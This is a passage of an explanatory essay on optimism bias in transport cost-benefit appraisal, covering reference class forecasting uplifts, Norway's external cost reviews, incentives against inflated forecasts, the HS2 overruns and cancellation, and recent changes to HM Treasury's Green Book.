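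This makes it harder to tell why a bad project was chosen. If Norway builds a remote road for regional reasons and it goes over budget, any international database will count the overrun as a forecasting error, even though the road was not chosen because of the analysis. Flyvbjerg and Bester's averages therefore measure how wrong the forecasts were, not how many projects went ahead because of them. The Swedish simulations are also limited, because they calculate what a government would gain by following the ranking, and governments often don't follow it.

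The two kinds of misallocation are also connected. A government that follows the ratio more closely should choose better projects as long as the estimates stay unbiased, but it also gives promoters a stronger reason to distort them.

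## What reduces the bias

Each remedy for biased estimates works on some errors but not others. For example, an agency that treats deliberate understatement as honest optimism will add an allowance that the promoter can anticipate and offset by understating further.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Uplifts based on past projects | The average optimism for a type of project | Differences between promoters |
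| Shrinkage towards a class average | Disappointment from choosing the highest estimates | Any slant the whole class shares |
| Common prices and discount rate | Promoters' freedom to pick convenient values | Errors in the common values |
| Outside review before approval | Careless or slanted estimates for one project | Decisions that ignore the analysis |
| Penalties and cost sharing | Strategic misrepresentation | Honest errors |
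| Review after opening | Ignorance of how past forecasts turned out | Errors in projects already under way |

### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the outcomes of similar past projects. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI brought it into British transport appraisal with *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). The Department for Transport's guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, still requires promoters to raise their cost estimates by an uplift drawn from similar projects. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's, revised the uplift figures in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020).

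The first step is to choose a class of at least 20 to 30 projects that resemble the new one. The consultants found no reliable difference between the overruns of bridges and tunnels, so they put both in one class. British roads seemed to differ from foreign ones, so the consultants gave them their own class of 202 projects.

The analyst then divides each past project's final cost by its estimate, after removing inflation and any allowance for risk, and ranks the results. Half of the British roads overran by 18% or less and four-fifths by 37% or less. The average overrun was 20%.

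Next, someone has to decide how much risk of an overrun to accept. A finance director who will tolerate a one-in-five chance should set aside an extra 37%, and one who will tolerate an even chance needs 18%. Cost-benefit analysis needs the expected cost, so the consultants recommend using the average.

The last step is to apply the uplift. If 100 is the example road's estimated cost at final approval, with no allowance for risk, the uplift raises it to 120 and the benefit-cost ratio falls from 1.38 to 1.15. Traffic on British roads averaged only 1% below forecast, so correcting the benefits as well lowers the ratio only slightly further, to 1.14.

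British projects pass through three approvals, and the uplift is larger at the earlier ones.

| Approval stage | Average uplift | Road's ratio | Uplift that covers four-fifths of roads | Road's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline case | 46% | 0.95 | 98% | 0.70 |
| Outline case | 23% | 1.12 | 54% | 0.90 |
| Full case | 20% | 1.15 | 37% | 1.01 |

The median overrun is 18% at all three stages, so the typical estimate does not improve as planning proceeds. Only the risk of a very large overrun shrinks. The consultants suggest that planners stay anchored to their first figure, and that major changes of scope affect only a minority of projects. The early uplifts may be less reliable than the later ones, because they seem to include the same general adjustment for every project type. For roads, railways, buildings, and bridges and tunnels, the four-fifths figure is 17 points higher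 at the outline stage than at final approval, and 61 points higher at the strategic stage.

The recommended average also leaves out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end. Suppose 95 of 100 past projects overran by 15% and five by 200%. The average across all 100 is 24%, but the trimmed average is 15%. A ministry that budgets with the trimmed figure will run short over many projects, because it also has to pay for the large overruns.

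### Where uplifts change the choice, and how accurate they are

Applying the same uplift to every road leaves their order unchanged, so uplifts matter more when roads compete with railways. In the earlier example, the railway had a forecast ratio of 2.0 and the road 1.5. Average cost uplifts of 30% for rail and 20% for roads reduce the ratios to 1.54 and 1.25, so the railway still ranks first. But past railways also attracted 25% less use than forecast on average. Correcting for both cost and use reduces the railway's ratio to 1.15 and the road's to 1.24. The 2004 guidance covered only costs, so it would have left the railway ahead.

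Most published tests of the method measure how accurately it predicts costs, not whether it leads to better choices. The consultants' review describes several. Bayram and Al-Jibouri took 420 Turkish building projects, built the distribution of overruns from three-quarters of them and tested it on the rest. The method gave the most accurate forecasts before design began, but simple regression was more accurate afterwards. Batselier and Vanhoucke compared it with two standard methods on 56 construction projects and found it more accurate, especially when the class contained only projects from the same company. In Saudi Arabia, Allaheim and colleagues made still more accurate forecasts with a model that also used the causes of past overruns.

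The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reported that estimates for British railways rose by only 7% on average between planning stages once they included the uplifts and contingencies then in use. This is good evidence about the average, but the ranking of projects depends on how much individual errors vary around it.

### Objections and Flyvbjerg's replies

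A flat uplift penalises careful promoters, as the flat deduction did in the earlier model, and gives them a reason to leave something out next time. *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (TransportXtra, 2017) reports a related complaint from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries that such large allowances distort comparisons between projects.

Flyvbjerg replies, in TransportXtra's *How optimism bias adjustments were derived and how they work*, that nine out of ten unadjusted forecasts cannot be trusted because costs overran. The method is meant to discount promoters' claims that their projects are exceptions. HM Treasury's advice, which the 2004 guidance follows, still lets analysts adjust for a project's particular features. An agency could also give lower uplifts to promoters with a record of accurate forecasts, but it would need to keep records by promoter.

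Promoters can also anticipate the uplift. If the uplift is 20%, a promoter who wants the ministry to see a cost of 100 can submit 83. The Department for Transport publishes its forecast curves in the *TAG* optimism bias workbook, so promoters can look up the figure. If enough of them do this, later reference classes will contain bigger overruns and the uplifts will rise, but only after the projects have been built, and the higher uplifts will apply to honest promoters too. Flyvbjerg never proposed uplifts as a complete answer, and the 2004 guidance also recommended independent appraisal and making local bodies share the cost of overruns.

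The choice of reference class can also be disputed. In 2004 the median cost uplift for railways was 40%, based on 46 projects. In 2020 it was 19%, based on 355. A railway with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 2.0 falls to 1.43 with the first uplift and 1.68 with the second. The ministry's boundary between low and medium value for money is 1.5, so the choice changes the railway's grade. Flyvbjerg's side responds with statistical tests, keeping projects together unless the data show a real difference. But the tests can disagree. For British and foreign road costs, one test found no reliable difference and three others found one. Railway use fell 10% short of forecast in Britain and 25% short worldwide, but the consultants recommended the worldwide figure because the British one came from only 14 projects. After a 30% cost uplift, the railway with a forecast ratio of 2.0 would have a ratio of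 1.15 using the worldwide shortfall and 1.38 using the British one.

Uplifts also overlap with shrinkage. A reference class contains only projects that officials chose and completed, so its average overrun already includes whatever the optimizer's curse added. An agency that applied the uplift and then shrank the result would correct for some of the same error twice.

### Outside review in Norway

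Norway tried to change the estimates themselves. Since 2000, outside consultants have reviewed the cost of large state projects before Parliament approves funding. The review applied to projects above 500 million kroner until 2011 and above 750 million after that. The finance ministry chooses the consultants by competition and excludes any who have already worked on the project. The consultants produce their own range of possible costs. Parliament then approves a spending limit close to the figure that has an 85% chance of being enough, but the road agency must manage the project to a lower figure that has a 50% chance. The agency does not control the reserve between the two figures, which addresses the long-standing concern that contractors will spend whatever the budget allows.

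Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, compared 18 large road projects from before the quality assurance scheme with 22 from after it. On average, costs went from 13.0% above the approved estimate to 10.8% below it, and the share of projects that overran fell from 72% to 27%.

Some of that swing comes from measuring against Parliament's limit, which is set to be sufficient 85% of the time, so a project that goes as expected will finish below it. About three of the 22 projects should have exceeded the limit, and six did, though the sample is too small to read much into the difference. For choosing between projects, the spread of the errors matters more than their average. The standard deviation of the errors fell from 21.5% to 17.2%, which would be a useful improvement, but with so few projects a change of that size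 could easily be chance.

Projects too small for review offer a rough control. Average overruns hardly changed for those under 100 million kroner, but the published averages imply that they fell from about 7% to about 1.5% for those above it. Large roads were therefore improving somewhat anyway, but the reviewed ones improved much more. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, later reported that 80% of reviewed projects stayed within Parliament's limit, and *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) found significantly smaller overruns using data from 96 projects.

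Since 2005, consultants in Norway have also reviewed the choice of concept, including its benefits, before the Cabinet lets planning continue. Most of the roads in the country's national plans still had a negative net present value. Reviews can make cost estimates more reliable without changing which roads are built.

A reviewer's independence also depends on their incentives. Norway's reviewers answer to the ministry that has to find the money. The World Bank also appraises projects that other people propose, but its staff had a reason to approve them because they had loans to make.

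### Rewards, penalties and reviews after opening

A penalty for inflated forecasts discourages exaggeration. In the earlier model, where a project needed a ratio of 1.5 to be approved, a promoter gained 18 from approval and lost 40 for each 1.0 of inflation, so no promoter added more than 0.45. If promoters expected later review to bring a further penalty of 15 per 1.0, the limit would drop to 0.33. The project with a true ratio of 1.1 would no longer be approved, but the one at 1.3 still would.

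Fining inaccurate forecasts is difficult because a miss caused by bad luck looks like one caused by exaggeration. An honest forecaster who faces a fine for every overrun will pad the cost estimate, as Norwegian officials seem to have done. Exempting the first 20% of any miss would reduce the padding, but promoters would then know how much they could exaggerate without being fined.

Evidence on such incentives is indirect and mixed. Norwegian planners forecast traffic more accurately on toll roads, where a shortfall could bankrupt the toll company, than on free ones. But the Transport and Infrastructure Council's *Optimism bias* notes that Australia's Productivity Commission singled out toll roads and tunnels for overestimated traffic, so having money at stake does not guarantee caution. *Do reforms reduce the magnitudes of cost overruns in road projects?* (Odeck, 2014) followed Norway's road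 builder as the government turned it from a monopoly into a competitive organisation. Overruns averaged only 4% on projects from 2004 to 2007, but the national auditor was pressing for lower overruns in the same years, so the reform may not be the only cause.

Penalties and uplifts both depend on someone checking how projects turned out. A 2019 review found that only 8% of spending on Britain's largest government projects was covered by suitable plans for measuring impact. The Evaluation Task Force, a government unit set up in 2021, reports that coverage has since grown considerably but remains incomplete. The 2020 update had traffic results for 219 British roads but only 14 British railways, so the ministry can correct road forecasts with domestic evidence but must use foreign evidence for rail.

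### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a railway that the British government planned to build from London to Birmingham and on to Manchester and Leeds. The responsible ministry had already required uplifts for six years when the first business case appeared, so HS2 is a test of an experienced system.

The estimated benefit-cost ratio of High Speed 2 fell over successive business cases. For London to Birmingham, including wider economic gains, the government put it at 2.7 in 2010, 2.0 in 2011 and 1.7 in 2013. For the whole network it was 2.6 in 2011, 2.3 in 2013 and 2017, and 1.5 in 2020. Weaker forecasts of growth in travel explain much of the early fall, and higher costs much of the later one. If benefits stayed the same, a 53% rise in cost would take the ratio from 2.3 to 1.5.

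The 2013 construction budget for HS2 was £42.6 billion, including £14.4 billion of contingency for overruns, about half the base estimate. In *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (2026), the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, put the cost of the London to Birmingham section alone at £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion, in a mixture of past and present prices.

According to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026), HS2's new cost estimate is £35.9 billion to £37.2 billion higher than the 2020 estimate, excluding inflation. If the increase is in the same prices as the new total, the real overrun since 2020 is between 57% and 69%. Four-fifths of past railways overran by 60% or less, measured from an estimate without contingency. HS2's 2020 estimate already included some contingency, so its overrun would be larger on that basis, which probably puts it among the worst fifth of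 railways. An average uplift of 30% would have been far too small for HS2. It could still be right across many railways, but the government was building only one on this scale and had no others whose better results could offset the overrun.

The auditors blamed most of the increase on "scope change, inefficient delivery and an underestimation of the time needed", as quoted in Railnews' *'More work needed' on HS2 reset* (2026). An uplift can predict such costs but does not prevent them.

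No uplift allowed for the other big loss, which came in October 2023, when the government cancelled all of HS2 north of Birmingham and with it the journeys that justified much of the spending in the south. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) reports that Parliament's spending watchdog concluded in 2024 that the remaining line was very poor value, with total costs well above its benefits. The forecasts for the full network had depended on later governments building it.

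Several official reviews looked at the project before that. The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary 2016 HS2* (2026) contains two internal reviews from 2016, which the government released with redactions. In 2020 another review, led by Douglas Oakervee, a former chairman of the company building the line, reported a benefit-cost ratio of 1.3 to 1.5 for the full network and recommended going ahead. Norway's rule would have excluded a reviewer with past ties to the company. Oakervee's deputy, Lord Berkeley, dissented and published his own report.

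By March 2026 the government had spent £46.8 billion, including on the cancelled section. Suppose the finished line were worth £70 billion (an invented figure) and would cost £95 billion in total, giving a benefit-cost ratio of 0.74. Once £47 billion has been spent, finishing the line costs another £48 billion and returns £1.46 for each further pound, ignoring discounting. Stopping at that point would be wrong, even though starting was a mistake. An early underestimate can therefore do lasting harm, because by the time the true cost emerges the analysis may favour completion.

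The Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1 decision to continue delivery* (2026) judged that running trains more slowly could save £1 billion to £2.5 billion and would barely affect the benefit-cost ratio. The auditors doubt that the saving will be as large as ministers think. Full services are now due between 2040 and 2043, up to 13 years later than the government expected in 2020. In November, *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (Vickers, 2026) reported on plans to bring back the Manchester section. Analysts of that section will have to do the same calculation, counting only the extra cost of going north because the southern line is now part of the comparison case.

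### The Green Book after the 2025 review

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) responded to complaints that the rules favoured London and the south-east. It found no conclusive evidence that the method itself was biased. It did find that business cases tend to compare ways of carrying out a given project, when it would often be more useful to compare different projects by how much they would help an area. This is another case of omitted alternatives, which more accurate forecasts would not supply.

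The 2026 edition is more than 40% shorter. It rejects fixed thresholds, which weakens the incentive to push a ratio just over the line, though officials must still scrutinise proposals with low ratios. Promoters may shift their effort to the unpriced benefits, where reviewers have fewer figures to check.

HM Treasury is also testing "place-based" business cases in Liverpool, Birmingham, Port Talbot and Plymouth, which assess a group of projects together. This can capture gains that arise when one project supports another, as when a station makes new housing worth building. It can also hide a weak project. If a station costs 100 and brings 60, and housing that does not depend on it costs 50 and brings 110, the package has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.13 even though the station loses 40. Analysts would need to report each project separately, with and without the others.

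On 28 October 2026 HM Treasury cut the headline discount rate in its guidance from 3.5% to 3%, as two outside academics, Freeman and Groom, had recommended (University of York, 2026). Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) described the cut as part of plans to increase investment, so it also suited the government. The lower rate will help long-lived projects such as railways most, whether or not their cost forecasts are sound.

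Since June 2025, departments have had to publish the business cases for their largest projects within four months of Treasury approval. This could let outsiders compare forecasts with results and build their own reference classes. A year later, five departments had published 14 business cases, and some others had published none of the ones they were required to.

HM Treasury expects the new approach, which looks beyond a single ratio, to shape decisions on Northern Powerhouse Rail, a plan for new lines across the north of England. In July 2026, members of the Public Accounts Committee said that the scheme had no detailed design after 12 years and that its £45 billion budget was "decoupled from reality" (Young, 2026, *Northern Powerhouse Rail risks becoming 'another HS2', MPs warn*).
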